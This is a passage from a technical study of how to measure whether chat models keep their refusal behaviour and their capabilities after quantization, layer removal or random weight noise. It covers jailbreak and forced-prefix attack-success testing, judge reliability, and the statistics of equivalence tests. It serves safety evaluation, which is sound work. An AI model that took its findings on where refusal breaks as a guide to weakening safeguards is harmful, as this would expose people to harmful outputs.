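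Shrestha and colleagues removed a quarter of the layers from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and then retrained it on the original model's replies. It kept nearly 90% of its accuracy on likelihood-scored benchmarks, compared with 63.4% on benchmarks that require written answers. Chance inflates this gap, because guessing averages about 32% on the seven likelihood-scored benchmarks. If the original model averaged 70% on them, subtracting chance from both models' scores lowers the 90% to about 81%, which leaves a gap of roughly 18 points. The two sets of benchmarks differ in their tasks as well as their scoring, so this comparison alone doesn't show which causes the gap.

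In a smaller test, the same group removed one layer at a time and gave the model 200 short sums, checking only whether the correct first token of the answer was the most likely one. Accuracy dropped sharply for some middle layers, even though the model didn't have to write anything. Part of the loss on GSM8K is therefore a loss of arithmetic, which a likelihood test can detect if it includes arithmetic. Fluency was a poor guide to whether a model could still answer correctly. Some Llama and Qwen models wrote normally but failed at maths, while a Mistral model with one layer missing gave valid answers and then rambled on.

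Deleting a layer is cruder than adding noise, so the same layers may not be fragile under both. But the lesson about which tests to run applies to both. Showing that a perturbed chat model still works requires at least one task that the model completes by generating text.

### Setting the margin before the test

The claim also needs a margin, which is the tolerance ε in the definition of parameter robustness. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) advises declaring the margin before running anything, preferably for a practical reason, and then checking whether the whole confidence interval for the difference lies within it. A margin chosen afterwards can always be made wide enough to contain the interval. Finding no statistically significant drop is not enough, because a test with too few questions will usually show none even if the model got worse.

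Few people declare a numerical margin for equivalence in advance. Singh examined 16 published claims that a compressed model was equivalent to its original, and none had declared one. *Choosing Quantized Code LLMs by File Size and Energy per Solved Task* (2026) did, allowing a loss of 3 points on 542 programming tasks. Its 4-bit copy of a 3-billion-weight model passed easily, while the copies with 1.5 and 7 billion weights narrowly missed, with adjusted p-values of 0.051.

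Good scores on GSM8K and IFEval are evidence that the perturbed model can still do simple maths and follow checkable instructions. They are only weak evidence that it can still write programs or handle long documents, and they are no evidence that it still refuses harmful requests, because neither benchmark tests refusal.

The number of questions needed depends on churn, the share of questions on which one model is right and the other wrong. For churn c and margin m, Singh's formula is

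n = (1.645 + 0.842)² c / m².

Using typical churn from public tests of quantized models, Singh calculates that a 2-point margin requires 2,164 questions on MMLU, 1,184 on GSM8K and 800 on IFEval. With these sizes, a one-sided test, which checks only for a drop in accuracy, has an 80% chance of passing a model whose true accuracy is unchanged. Singh describes them as sizes for a two-sided equivalence test, but that test would pass such a model only about 60% of the time and would need about 39% more questions to reach 80%. The one-sided test is the right one for parameter robustness as defined earlier, so these sizes are suitable here.

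GSM8K has 1,319 test problems, enough for a 2-point margin at typical churn. IFEval has only 541 prompts, but that is enough for a 3-point margin, which requires 356.

Suppose a tester allows a 3-point loss on GSM8K and finds 8% churn. The standard error of the difference is √(0.08/1319), or 0.78 points, so the one-sided 95% upper limit is 1.3 points above the measured loss. A measured loss of 1 point passes because its upper limit is 2.3 points, while a loss of 2 points fails because its limit is 3.3. Random noise may cause more churn than quantization does, and at 20% churn even a 1-point loss would narrowly fail. The tester should therefore measure churn in a pilot run on separate questions, then repeat the full test over several draws of the noise.

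## Measuring whether the perturbed model still refuses

A refusal test gives the original and the perturbed model the same prompts and compares their replies. The tester should:

1. Collect harmful requests, along with harmless requests that look harmful.
2. Run both models on all of them with the same settings and save the full replies.
3. Label each reply as complying, partly complying, refusing or incoherent, without knowing which model wrote it.
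4. Count how many labels changed in each direction.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for every new draw of the noise.

The **shift** is the perturbed model's ASR minus the original's. As in the accuracy tests, the **churn** is the share of prompts on which the two models' labels differ. Churn can be large even when the shift is close to zero.

### Which prompts to use

Peng and colleagues used the first 80 requests in AdvBench, a list of 520 harmful instructions. Chat models refuse nearly all of these, and the four in their study complied with at most 2.5% of the full list. Such blunt requests will show when refusal has collapsed, but they can miss a partial weakening, because a model that has become somewhat more willing to comply may still refuse them.

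Kaya's two tests are harder. One uses jailbreak prompts, and the other gives the model the start of a compliant reply to continue. The original Llama-3.2-3B complied with 45% of the jailbreak prompts. Qwen2.5-3B complied with 1.6% of 562 harmful requests when it wrote the whole reply, but with 18.0% when the first eight tokens of a compliant reply were already written.

Jailbreaks optimised against the original weights are a poor test of a perturbed model. Peng and colleagues tried six of these on LLaMA2-7B-chat and found that some small weight changes stopped them from working. An attacker could search for new jailbreaks that work on the perturbed model, so a lower attack success rate on the old ones is weak evidence of safety.

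The harmless prompts measure over-refusal. XSTest, a common choice, has 250 safe prompts that resemble unsafe ones, such as how to kill a computer process. Researchers need to run this test on the original model too, because its over-refusal rate is rarely zero. In Kaya's study, the original Qwen2.5-3B refused 26.0% of the XSTest prompts at least in part, and Llama-3.2-3B refused 17.2%.

### Why keyword detectors fail on damaged models

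The simplest way to score a reply is to search it for phrases like "I cannot" or "I apologize" and count any reply without one as a successful attack. Researchers still do this. *The Role of Fine-grained Harm Signals in LLM Safety* (2026) uses ten phrases. *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models* (2026) uses thirty for its main metric and counts a reply as a successful attack only if it is also at least ten characters long.

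Random words pass both tests, so a model that can no longer write a sentence gets an ASR near 100%. *REFLECTOR* (2026) points out this problem with the example "####", but treats such output as a safe refusal, which is also wrong because the model has not declined anything.

This error affects the published curves for random noise. Peng and colleagues scored replies by keyword, so a high ASR at α = ±0.5, where the printed replies are gibberish, is not evidence that the model would help. They found a similar curve with Llama Guard 2, a classifier that labels text safe or unsafe. But *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) found that Llama Guard often flagged nonsense from a disturbed model as unsafe, so the similar curve doesn't rule out the error. The HarmBench classifier was more accurate on the same replies because its instructions exclude irrelevant output.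 Peng and colleagues' fluency check is better evidence that the ASR reflects real compliance, at least for α between about −0.4 and 0.4.

Keyword detectors can also misclassify nonsense as refusal. Peng and colleagues tested LLaMA2-7B, a base model without safety training, using the chat model's template, which includes a system prompt instructing the model to be helpful and avoid harmful content. The base model repeated the system prompt, and the detector counted the repetition as a refusal, so the model's ASR came out below 100% even though it hadn't refused. The detector would make the same error with a perturbed chat model that starts repeating its system prompt.

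Searching for harmful words can be worse than searching for refusal phrases. *Safer Content or Firmer Refusals?* (2026) describes one such score, which gives 30 points to a polite refusal containing the words "harmful", "illegal" and "address", and zero to a dangerous answer that avoids the listed words.

These errors can be large. In *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, Kadadekar (2026) scored quantized models with both a phrase matcher and a language model judge, and flagged any model whose two refusal rates differed by at least 20 percentage points. For a 4-bit copy of Mistral-7B, they differed by 65. In *Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026), a phrase matcher agreed with people on 80.0% of replies and found more refusals than they did.

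A phrase matcher's error can vary between models, which is worse than a constant error that would partly cancel when the tester compares them. *INSEP* (2026) tested models trained with two different defences and found that a phrase matcher and a judge agreed on 88% of prompts for one defence and 65% for the other. Much of the disagreement came from evasive non-answers that contained no refusal phrase. Weight noise can also change how a model words its refusals, so the measured refusal rate may change when only the wording has changed.

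### Four labels instead of two

Kaya's judge, a 14-billion-weight language model, reads the request and the whole reply, then labels the reply as complying, partly complying, not complying or incoherent. Kaya counts partial compliance as compliance. *Graph-Regularized Sparse Autoencoders for LLM Safety Steering* (2025) also uses four labels, including "other" for replies that are neither compliance nor refusal. A judge that reads the content is essential when the tester has written the start of the reply, because a phrase matcher looks for refusals only there.

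Incoherent replies should stay in the total used to compute the ASR, and their share should be reported next to it. Suppose a noisy model writes gibberish for 60% of harmful prompts, refuses 36% and complies with 4%. Its ASR is 4%, but it complied in 10% of its coherent replies. If the original model's ASR was 10%, the noise appears to have more than halved the risk, even though the model is just as likely to comply when its reply is coherent.

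Over-refusal needs the same kind of judge. On harmless prompts, Kaya counted both partial and full refusals as refusals.

### Checking the judge against people

Language models make mistakes as judges too. Kadadekar had a second model relabel 11,470 replies, and it agreed with his main judge on 89.9%. But two models can make the same mistakes, so people have to label some of the replies. Kaya labelled 800 himself without knowing which copy of the model had written each one. Weighted to represent all 562 prompts, his labels matched the judge's on 78% of replies from Qwen2.5-3B, 81% from Llama-3.2-3B and 90% from Qwen3-4B.

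The 90% agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because most of Qwen3-4B's replies were harmless. Two labellers who assigned labels at random, at their usual rates, would agree on about 79% of the replies. Cohen's kappa corrects for this and is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. It was 0.50, 0.60 and 0.52 for the three models, and Kaya had set 0.60 as his minimum.

Much of the disagreement came from cutting replies off at 128 tokens. Many of Qwen2.5-3B's replies began with something like a refusal, then started to comply, and were cut off around then. Kaya counted a reply that had clearly begun to deliver harmful content, while the judge tended to count only replies that contained the content itself. They disagreed on 27.9% of the truncated replies and 12.9% of the complete ones. Testers should let replies finish if they can, or decide beforehand how to label a reply that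 stops midway.

A judge that misses harm also makes shifts look smaller. Let A be the true ASR, s the share of harmful replies that the judge catches, and f the share of other replies that it wrongly flags. Then

measured ASR = sA + f(1 − A).

If s and f are the same for both models, subtracting one measured ASR from the other gives

measured shift = (s − f) × true shift.

For Qwen2.5-3B, the judge labelled 21.1% of replies harmful and Kaya labelled 38.3% harmful. Kaya agreed with 86% to 92% of the judge's harmful labels. If we take 89%, the judge catches about 49% of the replies Kaya considers harmful (s) and wrongly flags about 4% of the rest (f). A true shift of 10 points would then appear as about 4.5 points in the judge's labels, so a tolerance of 5 points on those labels would allow a shift of about 11 points on Kaya's.

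This correction fails if the perturbation changes s or f, for instance by making the model ramble so that more replies reach the limit. The human labels should therefore cover replies from both models. In Kaya's 4-bit test of Qwen2.5-3B, the shift was in the same direction by both measures, but it was 6.2 points according to the judge and 19.4 points, with a wide interval, according to the human labels.

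### How many labels change when almost nothing else does

Even with a perfect judge, the tester needs to know how many labels would change under a perturbation that should be harmless. Kaya measured this with 8-bit copies of his three models, again with eight tokens of a compliant reply already written. The copies' likelihoods barely differ from the originals'.

| Model | Replies identical to the original's | Labels changed | Shift in ASR |
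|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 8% | 9.6% | +0.7 points |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 35% | 10.1% | −1.2 points |
| Qwen3-4B | 7% | 3.0% | −1.2 points |

None of the three shifts was statistically significant. Random variation between runs can't explain the changed labels, because the models always output the most likely next token. Two of the original models produced exactly the same text when rerun on 100 prompts.

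Kaya's explanation is that many of these replies were close to the boundary between complying and refusing. A tiny change in the weights can replace an early token with one that was almost as likely, which changes the rest of the reply. The reply is about equally likely to move towards compliance or refusal. At 4 bits, roughly twice as many replies switched between the two.

Some software setups produce churn even when the weights don't change. *When LLMs get significantly worse* (Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2026) explains that the same model can give different replies on different hardware, or when the server groups requests into different batches, because these differences can change the order of additions, which affects rounding. Running the original model twice shows how much churn the setup adds by itself.

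### From changed labels to a shift

For Qwen2.5-3B, 54 of the 562 labels changed (9.6%), and the compliance rate shifted by 0.7 points, a net change of 4 replies. Since the changes in the two directions total 54 and differ by 4, 29 replies changed to compliance and 25 changed away from it. The original model complied with 101 prompts (18.0%), and the rest of the table follows from these counts.

| | 8-bit copy complies | 8-bit copy does not |
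|---|---|---|
| **Original complies** | 76 | 25 |
| **Original does not** | 29 | 432 |

A tester who looked only at the 29 prompts that only the original refused would conclude that 8-bit rounding had damaged refusal. A tester can easily make this mistake by keeping only the 461 prompts that the original refused. The original's ASR is then zero by construction, and the 8-bit copy's is 29/461, or 6.3%. This selection excludes the 25 prompts that changed in the other direction. Testers should therefore choose prompts without looking at which ones the original refuses.

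McNemar's test uses only the changed labels. If the perturbation has no effect on the overall rate, each changed label is equally likely to go either way, so 54 changes should behave like 54 tosses of a fair coin. Let b be the number of changes in one direction and c the number in the other. *Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits* (2026) gives the exact two-sided p-value:

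p = min{1, 2 Pr[Binom(b + c, ½) ≤ min(b, c)]}.

For 29 and 25, p is 0.68, so a split at least this uneven would happen about two times in three by chance. With 54 changes, p falls below 0.05 at a split of about 35 to 19, or a shift of 2.8 points. A tester who only wants to detect a loss of refusal can use the one-sided version Kübler and colleagues recommend, which here halves p to 0.34.

A paired comparison of the two rates gives the shift a standard error of 1.3 points. Comparing them as if they came from different prompts would raise it to 2.3 points.

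Testing many draws also produces false alarms. Across 20 independent tests of harmless perturbations, the chance that at least one has a p-value below 0.05 can be as high as 64%. Kaya used the Holm correction, which requires stronger evidence as the number of tests grows. One of his 8-bit copies of Llama-3.2-3B, made with different software, complied 2.8 percentage points less often than its original. The difference had a p-value of 0.027 before correction and 0.11 after.

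### Showing that refusal survived

A p-value of 0.68 does not show that refusal survived, just as a non-significant drop in accuracy does not show that a model still works. Suppose a tester uses 50 prompts, and six labels change from refusal to compliance while two change the other way. The p-value is 0.29, even though the ASR has risen by 8 points and the data are compatible with a rise of 17.

Showing retention takes a margin, as it does for function. An equivalence test at ±5 points passes only if the whole 90% interval for the shift lies between −5 and +5. With N prompts, an approximate interval is

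(c − b)/N ± 1.645 × √(b + c − (c − b)²/N) / N,

where c now counts changes to compliance and b counts changes away from it. For the 8-bit copy of Qwen2.5-3B this gives −1.4 to +2.9 points, so the copy passes at ±5 points but would fail at ±2. By the same calculation, the other two 8-bit copies also pass at ±5.

A test can find no significant difference and still fail to show equivalence. In Kaya's 4-bit test of Llama-3.2-3B, the shift measured from human labels was only +0.7 points, but the 90% interval ran from −9.1 to +10.7 because relatively few replies had human labels. Singh found that 69% of 1,398 published accuracy comparisons between older quantized models and their originals showed neither a significant difference nor equivalence within 2 points.

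A statistically significant difference can also be small. *NOLLI* (2026), a benchmark of puzzles in English and Korean, found significant differences between the two languages for four models, but all were well within its margin of ±10 points.

Almost any comparison will pass if the margin is wide enough. In *MisconceptDialogue* (2026), which compared versions of an AI tutor, 3 of 15 comparisons passed at ±5 points and all 15 passed at ±10. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) instead reports the smallest margin that its data would pass, so readers can apply their own tolerance. For the 8-bit copy of Qwen2.5-3B, that margin is 2.9 points.

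Even a margin of ±5 points can be too wide when the original model almost never complies. With none of its reply written for it, Qwen2.5-3B complied with 9 of Kaya's 562 requests at full precision and 24 at 4 bits. That rise of 2.7 points is within the margin, although harmful replies nearly tripled. For plain harmful requests, a margin of one or two points makes more sense.

The test needs about 340 prompts at 10% churn, or about 690 at 20%, to have an 80% chance of passing at ±5 points when the true shift is zero. With 80 prompts and 10% churn, the interval is the measured shift ±5.8 points, so the test can't pass even if the measured shift is zero. Eighty prompts are enough to detect a rise in ASR from near zero to near 100%, which is what Peng and colleagues used them for.

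These formulas fail when no labels change. If both models refuse every prompt, the interval has zero width, which wrongly implies that the result is certain. In *SomaliBench Eval* (2026), a model refused all 100 prompts, so resampling them always gave 100% again. The paper instead reported a Wilson interval of 96% to 100%, which accounts for the sample size.

### Prompts and noise draws vary separately

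So far the comparison has involved one perturbed model, but a claim about random noise also has to account for variation between draws. Let S² be the variance of the measured shifts across draws, τ² the variance of the true shifts, and v the variance that comes from testing each draw on a limited number of prompts. Roughly,

S² = τ² + v.

Kaya ran six random controls on each of two models, and the balance between variation from the limited number of prompts and real differences between the draws was not the same in both. In Llama-3.2-3B, tested on 400 jailbreak prompts, the six shifts had a standard deviation of 5.0 points. His confidence intervals imply that the limited number of prompts would account for only about 2.1 points, and real differences between the draws for about 4.6. In Qwen2.5-3B, tested with forced starts, the standard deviation was 2.1 points, and the prompts alone would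 account for about 1.7.

These estimates are rough, and Kaya's controls mix two types of random perturbation. But if the Llama figures are about right, using four times as many prompts would reduce the spread only from 5.0 to 4.7 points. The tester would learn much more from testing additional draws.

An average can also hide failures on particular prompts. *Prompt Injection Evaluations* (2026) varied the wording of harmful requests to GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o. Both models refused more than 94% of the variants, yet about a third of the original requests succeeded in at least one wording. The same could happen across noise draws, so testers should also report how many prompts each model refused in every draw.

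If every draw passes, the reasoning behind the earlier figure of 59 clean draws limits how often others would fail. When the true failure rate is p, N independent draws all pass with probability (1 − p)ᴺ. The 95% upper bound is the p at which this falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ᴺ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/N) ≈ 3/N.

The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. For 20 draws it gives a bound of 15%, and the exact bound is 13.9%. Twenty clean draws are therefore compatible with noise that breaks refusal about one time in seven. Lowering the bound to 3% takes about 100 clean draws.

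N is the number of draws, not prompts, so testing each of the 20 draws on 400 prompts still leaves the bound at 14%. The bound also applies only to noise of the same kind and size as the noise tested.

### A complete audit with invented numbers

All the numbers in this example are invented. A tester wants to know whether a chat model with 8 billion weights still refuses harmful prompts after she adds Gaussian noise to each weight matrix, scaled to 10% of that matrix's norm. She tests 20 random draws of the noise on 400 harmful prompts, 250 harmless prompts that look harmful, and the GSM8K maths problems. The original model complies with 48 of the harmful prompts, an attack success rate (ASR) of 12.0%. She has checked the judge against human labels on replies from the original and several noisy models, and found few errors.

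Before running the test, she writes down her criteria for whether a draw works. She must be able to rule out, with 95% confidence, both a fall of 5 points or more in maths accuracy and a rise of 10 points or more in over-refusal. At most 2% of the draw's replies may be incoherent. She includes over-refusal because a model that refuses ordinary users' requests is not working properly.

For refusal she uses a one-sided margin of 5 points. A draw has kept refusal if the whole 90% interval for the shift in ASR is below +5, and has lost it if the whole interval is above +5. Otherwise the result is unclear. Three of the working draws come out like this:

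| Draw | Now comply | No longer comply | ASR | Shift (90% interval) | McNemar p | Refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 17 | 13 | 13.0% | +1.0 (−1.3 to +3.3) | 0.58 | Kept |
| B | 40 | 28 | 15.0% | +3.0 (−0.4 to +6.4) | 0.18 | Unclear |
| C | 70 | 10 | 27.0% | +15.0 (+11.5 to +18.5) | < 0.001 | Lost |

Draw B shows no significant shift on McNemar's test, so a tester who relied on that test would have passed the draw. But a rise of 6 points is still plausible, and she needs more prompts to determine whether there was one.

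Over all 20 draws, she finds:

| Outcome | Draws | Average ASR |
|---|---|---|
| Works and has kept refusal | 13 | 12.5% |
| Works, refusal unclear | 1 | 15.0% |
| Works but has lost refusal | 2 | 28.0% |
| Does not work | 4 | 4.0% |

She reports three shares, with exact 95% binomial intervals:

- 16 of 20 draws work, or 80% (56% to 94%).
- 13 of the 16 working draws have kept refusal, or 81% (54% to 96%).
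- 2 of 20 draws work but have lost refusal, or 10% (1% to 32%). If the unclear draw has lost it too, the share is 15%.

The average ASR over all 20 draws is 12.5%, only half a percentage point above the original model's, because the low ASRs of the four broken models offset the high ASRs of the two dangerous ones. Counting every draw with a low ASR as safe would also be misleading, because the 17 passes out of 20 would include the four broken models, which nobody could use.

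Two of the broken models each answer 60% of the harmful prompts with gibberish. A keyword detector would give each an ASR of at least 60%, so a tester who relied on it and skipped the functional tests would report that four draws had lost refusal instead of two.

The tester can claim that noise of this size sometimes leaves this model working but makes it comply with many more harmful requests. She can't say precisely how often this happens. If it happens in about 10% of draws, estimating that share to within 5 percentage points would take about 140 draws.

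## What experiments with random noise have found

Peng and colleagues concluded that refusal is stable under small random changes to the weights. Two years later, Liu and colleagues ran a similar test and concluded that refusal is fragile. Their results differ less than their conclusions do, because the two groups used different prompts, scorers and standards for what counts as a serious loss.

### The safety basin

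Peng and colleagues first described the safety basin in 2024. They tested Vicuna-7B-v1.5, Mistral-7B-instruct-v0.2, LLaMA2-7B-chat and LLaMA3-8B-instruct. They took 20 steps along each random direction, from α = −0.5 to α = 0.5, and at every step scored the replies to 80 AdvBench requests by keyword.

In all four curves, ASR stays near the original model's level around α = 0 and then climbs so steeply on both sides that Peng and colleagues compare it to a step function. They got a similar shape with Llama Guard 2 as the judge, and with a second set of prompts based on the uses that Meta and OpenAI prohibit. LLaMA2-13B-chat had a wider basin than the 7B version, though one pair of models is weak evidence about the effect of size in general.

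The flat part of the curve may not be exactly flat, because each point is based on only 80 prompts. A model that complies with none of them could still have a true ASR as high as 3.7% (at 95% confidence). The tested points are also 0.05 apart, so the curves can't show whether the rise is a sudden jump or a gradual increase over one or two intervals.

Peng and colleagues call the safety basin universal among popular open models. That is a strong claim to base on four models of 7 or 8 billion weights, tested along eight random directions for LLaMA2-7B-chat and three for each of the others. Even if refusal held near the original weights in all eight directions, up to 31% of random directions could behave differently, at 95% confidence.

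### What VISAGE averages

To turn each curve into a single score, Peng and colleagues defined VISAGE:

VISAGE = E[S_max − S(α)], with α uniform between −0.5 and 0.5, subject to S(α) < S_max.

Here S(α) is the ASR in percent, S_max is 100, and E is the average over the sampled points and directions. A higher score means a safer neighbourhood.

The condition at the end can make the measure insensitive to a basin's width. In an idealised basin, ASR is 0 up to a distance w from the origin and 100 beyond it. A plain average over the whole line gives 200w, so a basin with w = 0.1 scores 20 and one with w = 0.4 scores 80. If the average excludes every point where ASR has reached 100, both basins score 100.

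The published scores fit the second reading better. Along the direction that Peng and colleagues checked for fluency, LLaMA2-7B-chat stops writing fluently beyond about 0.4, and a keyword detector would count most of the gibberish as compliance. If ASR is near 100 over that outer fifth of the line, a plain average can't be much above 80, but the model's published score is 85.3. Peng and colleagues describe VISAGE as an average depth and leave a measure of width to future work.

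On either reading, most of the range from −0.5 to 0.5 covers changes much larger than people usually make. The estimate for 4-bit rounding error was about 9% of the weights' norm, and perturbations of up to 10% occupy only a fifth of the range. A tester who cares about rounding should look at the curve in that fifth instead of the average.

Small differences in VISAGE may also be unreliable. LLaMA3-8B-instruct, which has no system prompt of its own, scores 90.4 with LLaMA2's. Mistral-7B-instruct-v0.2 scores 82.0 and Vicuna-7B-v1.5 scores 77.4, but Vicuna's score is 73.3 in another table of the same paper. The 4.1-point discrepancy is larger than the gap between LLaMA2 and Mistral.

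Some differences are too large to dismiss this way. When Peng and colleagues removed the default system prompt, the score of an older Mistral model, v0.1, fell from 74.1 to 20.8, while LLaMA2-7B-chat lost less than five points. A basin therefore depends on the system prompt as well as the model, and anyone who downloads the weights can delete the prompt. In one of the Vicuna models without a system prompt, the original weights were at a local maximum of attack success rate, so some slightly noisy copies refused more than the original.

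### Does capability decline differently?

Peng and colleagues contrast the basin with capability, which they describe as highest at the original weights and falling gradually as noise increases. Their evidence for this contrast comes from three MMLU subjects (abstract algebra, US history and US foreign policy), one model and one random direction.

Their curves don't quite match the description. The algebra score peaks at α = 0.2, and the foreign policy score is slightly better at α = 0.15 than at the origin. These bumps may well be due to chance. The algebra test has only 100 questions, so a score near 30% has a standard error of about 4.6 points, and the best of some twenty noisy scores will often lie away from the origin. This imprecision also makes it hard to tell a gradual decline from a flat stretch followed by a drop.

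The two scales also differ. ASR can rise from 0 to 100, but a model that starts at 60% on four-option questions can only fall to about 25%, the score expected from guessing, so even a sudden and total collapse in capability would look milder on the same axes. Correcting for chance would fix that, but not the deeper problem that the AdvBench prompts are more alike than the exam questions. AdvBench requests are nearly all blunt, and a chat model refuses nearly all of them firmly, while exam questions range from easy to impossible. That difference alone could make refusal fail suddenly and capability decline gradually.

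### How a threshold could produce a steep rise

A simple model makes this concrete. It is an illustration with invented numbers, and nobody has fitted it to the experiments above.

Suppose that refusal depends on the first few tokens of the reply. Let the margin m be the log-probability of a refusing opening minus that of the best compliant opening. A model that always picks the likeliest opening refuses whenever m is positive. Noise in the weights shifts the margin by a random amount, which the model takes to be Gaussian with mean zero and standard deviation s. The reply flips to compliance if the shift is below −m, so

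probability of a flip = Φ(−m/s),

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard Gaussian number is less than x. Say that s is 1 nat when the noise is 5% of the weights' norm, and that it grows in proportion to the noise.

| Relative noise size | s | Flips at m = 8 | Flips at m = 4 | Flips at m = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1 | almost never | 0.003% | 16% |
| 10% | 2 | 0.003% | 2.3% | 31% |
| 20% | 4 | 2.3% | 16% | 40% |
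| 30% | 6 | 9% | 25% | 43% |
| 50% | 10 | 21% | 34% | 46% |

At m = 4, doubling the noise from 5% to 10% makes a refusal about 700 times as likely to flip. Both probabilities would still look close to zero on a graph, and the visible rise would start at a higher noise level. Firm refusals (m = 8) look stable up to 20% noise, while borderline ones (m = 1) begin to flip with even a little noise. The same model can therefore look robust on AdvBench and fragile on harder prompts.

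The table averages over many draws of the noise, but along one fixed direction the change can be much sharper. For small α the margin is roughly m + gα, where g is the slope in that direction, so a single request flips at about α = −m/g. If 80 requests have margins between 7 and 9 nats and each loses 30 nats per unit of α, they all flip between α = 0.23 and α = 0.30. On a grid with steps of 0.05, the refusal rate appears to drop suddenly. If exam questions have margins spread evenly from 0 to 9 nats, they fail one after another from α = 0 to α = 0.30 and accuracy falls gradually, even though the noise reduces their margins at the same rate.

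Noise can also make a model refuse prompts with negative margins, which the original model answers. This may be why some jailbreaks stop working on slightly perturbed models, and why noise made Vicuna safer when it had no system prompt.

The model fits the results badly in two respects. It predicts that, along a straight line, each request flips on only one side of the origin, yet ASR rises on both sides. It also caps the average flip rate at 50%, because a shift with mean zero is as likely to strengthen refusal as to weaken it, but Peng and colleagues describe safety outside the basin as fully compromised. One explanation is that larger noise also lowers the average margin, perhaps because a damaged language model no longer detects that a request is harmful and answers it by default. If the average margin drops by d, the flip rate becomes Φ((d − m)/s), which can approach 100%. Another explanation,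 compatible with the first, is that the keyword detector counted gibberish as compliance.

A tester can check much of this by recording the log-probabilities of a few standard reply openings for every prompt and every noise draw. This takes far less computation than generating whole replies, but it would miss replies that open with an apology and then comply.

### Weight noise under three judges

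Liu and colleagues added Gaussian noise to all the weights of two models and scored the replies to HarmBench requests with HarmBench's classifier, with Llama Guard 3, and by checking whether the reply began with a standard refusal phrase. They measured task accuracy as the average over eleven benchmarks.

| Model and noise | Perplexity | Task accuracy | ASR, HarmBench | ASR, Llama Guard 3 | ASR, refusal phrases |
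|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct, original | 8.3 | 67.8% | 10.7% | 8.3% | 13.3% |
| σ = 1 | 10.4 | 64.9% | 14.7% | 11.0% | 16.3% |
| σ = 1.5 | 13.9 | 62.3% | 15.7% | 15.3% | 21.7% |
| σ = 2 | 20.8 | 59.9% | 16.7% | 22.3% | 28.3% |
| Qwen2-7B-Instruct, original | 7.6 | 68.4% | 29.7% | 30.7% | 33.3% |
| σ = 1 | 10.0 | 65.0% | 31.4% | 32.7% | 33.1% |
| σ = 1.5 | 13.9 | 62.3% | 30.2% | 33.8% | 35.9% |
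| σ = 2 | 22.1 | 59.6% | 24.9% | 39.0% | 39.9% |

Noise weakens refusal in Llama-3-8B-Instruct by all three judges' measures, but the size of the effect varies. At σ = 2, harmful replies rise by 6.0 percentage points on the HarmBench classifier, while replies without a refusal rise by 15.0 points on the phrase check. Some of the extra replies without a refusal are presumably evasive, garbled or too vague to help anyone. The HarmBench figure is the better guide to danger, but it is also the least certain. Every rate for the noisy Llama models is a whole number of 300ths, which suggests 300 prompts and a single draw of noise at each level. If the noisy and original models had answered separate sets of 300 prompts, the 6.0-point rise would have a standard error of about 2.8 points. Comparing the two models' replies prompt by prompt would probably reduce that error, but it would not show how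 the results vary between draws of noise.

For Qwen2-7B-Instruct, the judges' results differ even in the direction of the change. At σ = 2, the HarmBench classifier labels 4.8 points fewer replies harmful than for the original model, while the other two judges label 8.3 and 6.6 points more. The more likely explanation is that noise made more of the replies incoherent. The HarmBench classifier doesn't count incoherent text as harmful, whereas a phrase check does and Llama Guard often does. A single odd draw is a less likely explanation, because the rates for the noisy Qwen2 models are multiples of 1/900, which fits an average over three draws.

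An extreme case in the same appendix supports this. When Liu and colleagues quantized both the weights and the activations of Qwen2-7B-Instruct to 4 bits, which wrecked the model, the ASR was 0% by the HarmBench classifier, 72.3% by Llama Guard 3 and 100% by the phrase check. The judges' scores also diverged on a version of Llama-3-8B-Instruct with extra safety training. As the noise rose from σ = 2 to σ = 3, perplexity rose from 21.7 to 63.6. Over the same range, ASR rose from 10.7% to 38.0% by Llama Guard 3 but fell from 12.0% to 11.3% by the HarmBench classifier.

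These results are compatible with a safety basin. By the earlier rough conversion, σ = 2 is about 30% of the weights' norm, which is large by the standards of Peng and colleagues' curves. A rise of 6 points would be about five extra compliant replies among 80 prompts, which is easy to overlook on a graph that runs from 0 to 100. HarmBench requests also seem to have smaller margins for this model, since the unperturbed version complies with 10.7% of them but only 0.4% of AdvBench requests. A model that still refuses most requests at 30% noise but gives about 50% more harmful replies than the original could reasonably be called either "stable" or "fragile".

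### Does refusal vary more between draws?

Badkur and Dak focus on how much results vary across seeds rather than on the average. The coefficient of variation (the standard deviation across seeds divided by the mean) is 67.6% for refusal and below 13% for capabilities. They interpret this gap as a sign that refusal responds to noise in a qualitatively different way from capabilities.

The difficulty is the denominator. Suppose each of n prompts independently produces a harmful reply with probability p in each draw. The coefficient of variation of the ASR is then

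CV = √((1 − p)/(np)).

With 100 prompts and an attack success rate (ASR) of 2%, chance alone gives a coefficient of variation (CV, the standard deviation divided by the mean) of 70%, even if every noise draw has the same underlying ASR. The same replies give a CV of 1.4% when it is calculated from the refusal rate of 98%. An accuracy of 60% on 100 questions gives a CV of 8%. A contrast like the one Badkur and Dak report could therefore arise only because one score was close to zero and the others were not.

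The abstract doesn't say which rate the CV of 67.6% is based on. If it was the share of harmful requests refused, the low-base-rate explanation works only if noise had already destroyed most refusals. A rate between 0 and 1 with mean μ can't have a standard deviation above √(μ(1 − μ)), so a CV of 67.6% requires a mean refusal rate of at most about 69%, or slightly more if there were only a few draws. Noise would then have seriously damaged refusal on average, which would be an important result in itself. If the CV was instead based on a low ASR, the variation could be tiny in absolute terms. With a mean of 5%, a CV of 67.6% is a standard deviation of 3.4 points. For comparison, GSM8K accuracy was around 36% at σ = 0.2, where a CV of 13% would be 4.7 points. Reporting the mean and standard deviation in percentage points would resolve the ambiguity.

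There are still reasons to expect large differences between draws. In the threshold model, suppose every request has a margin of 4 nats and s is 2, so that 2.3% of replies flip on average. If noise shifts each request's margin independently, a tester with 400 prompts will measure an ASR close to 2.3% in every draw. But if harmful requests share one mechanism for refusal, noise may shift all their margins together. The model then complies with every request in about one draw in 44 and refuses them all in the rest. The average ASR is still 2.3%, but a tester who tries 20 draws has a 63% chance of seeing no failures.

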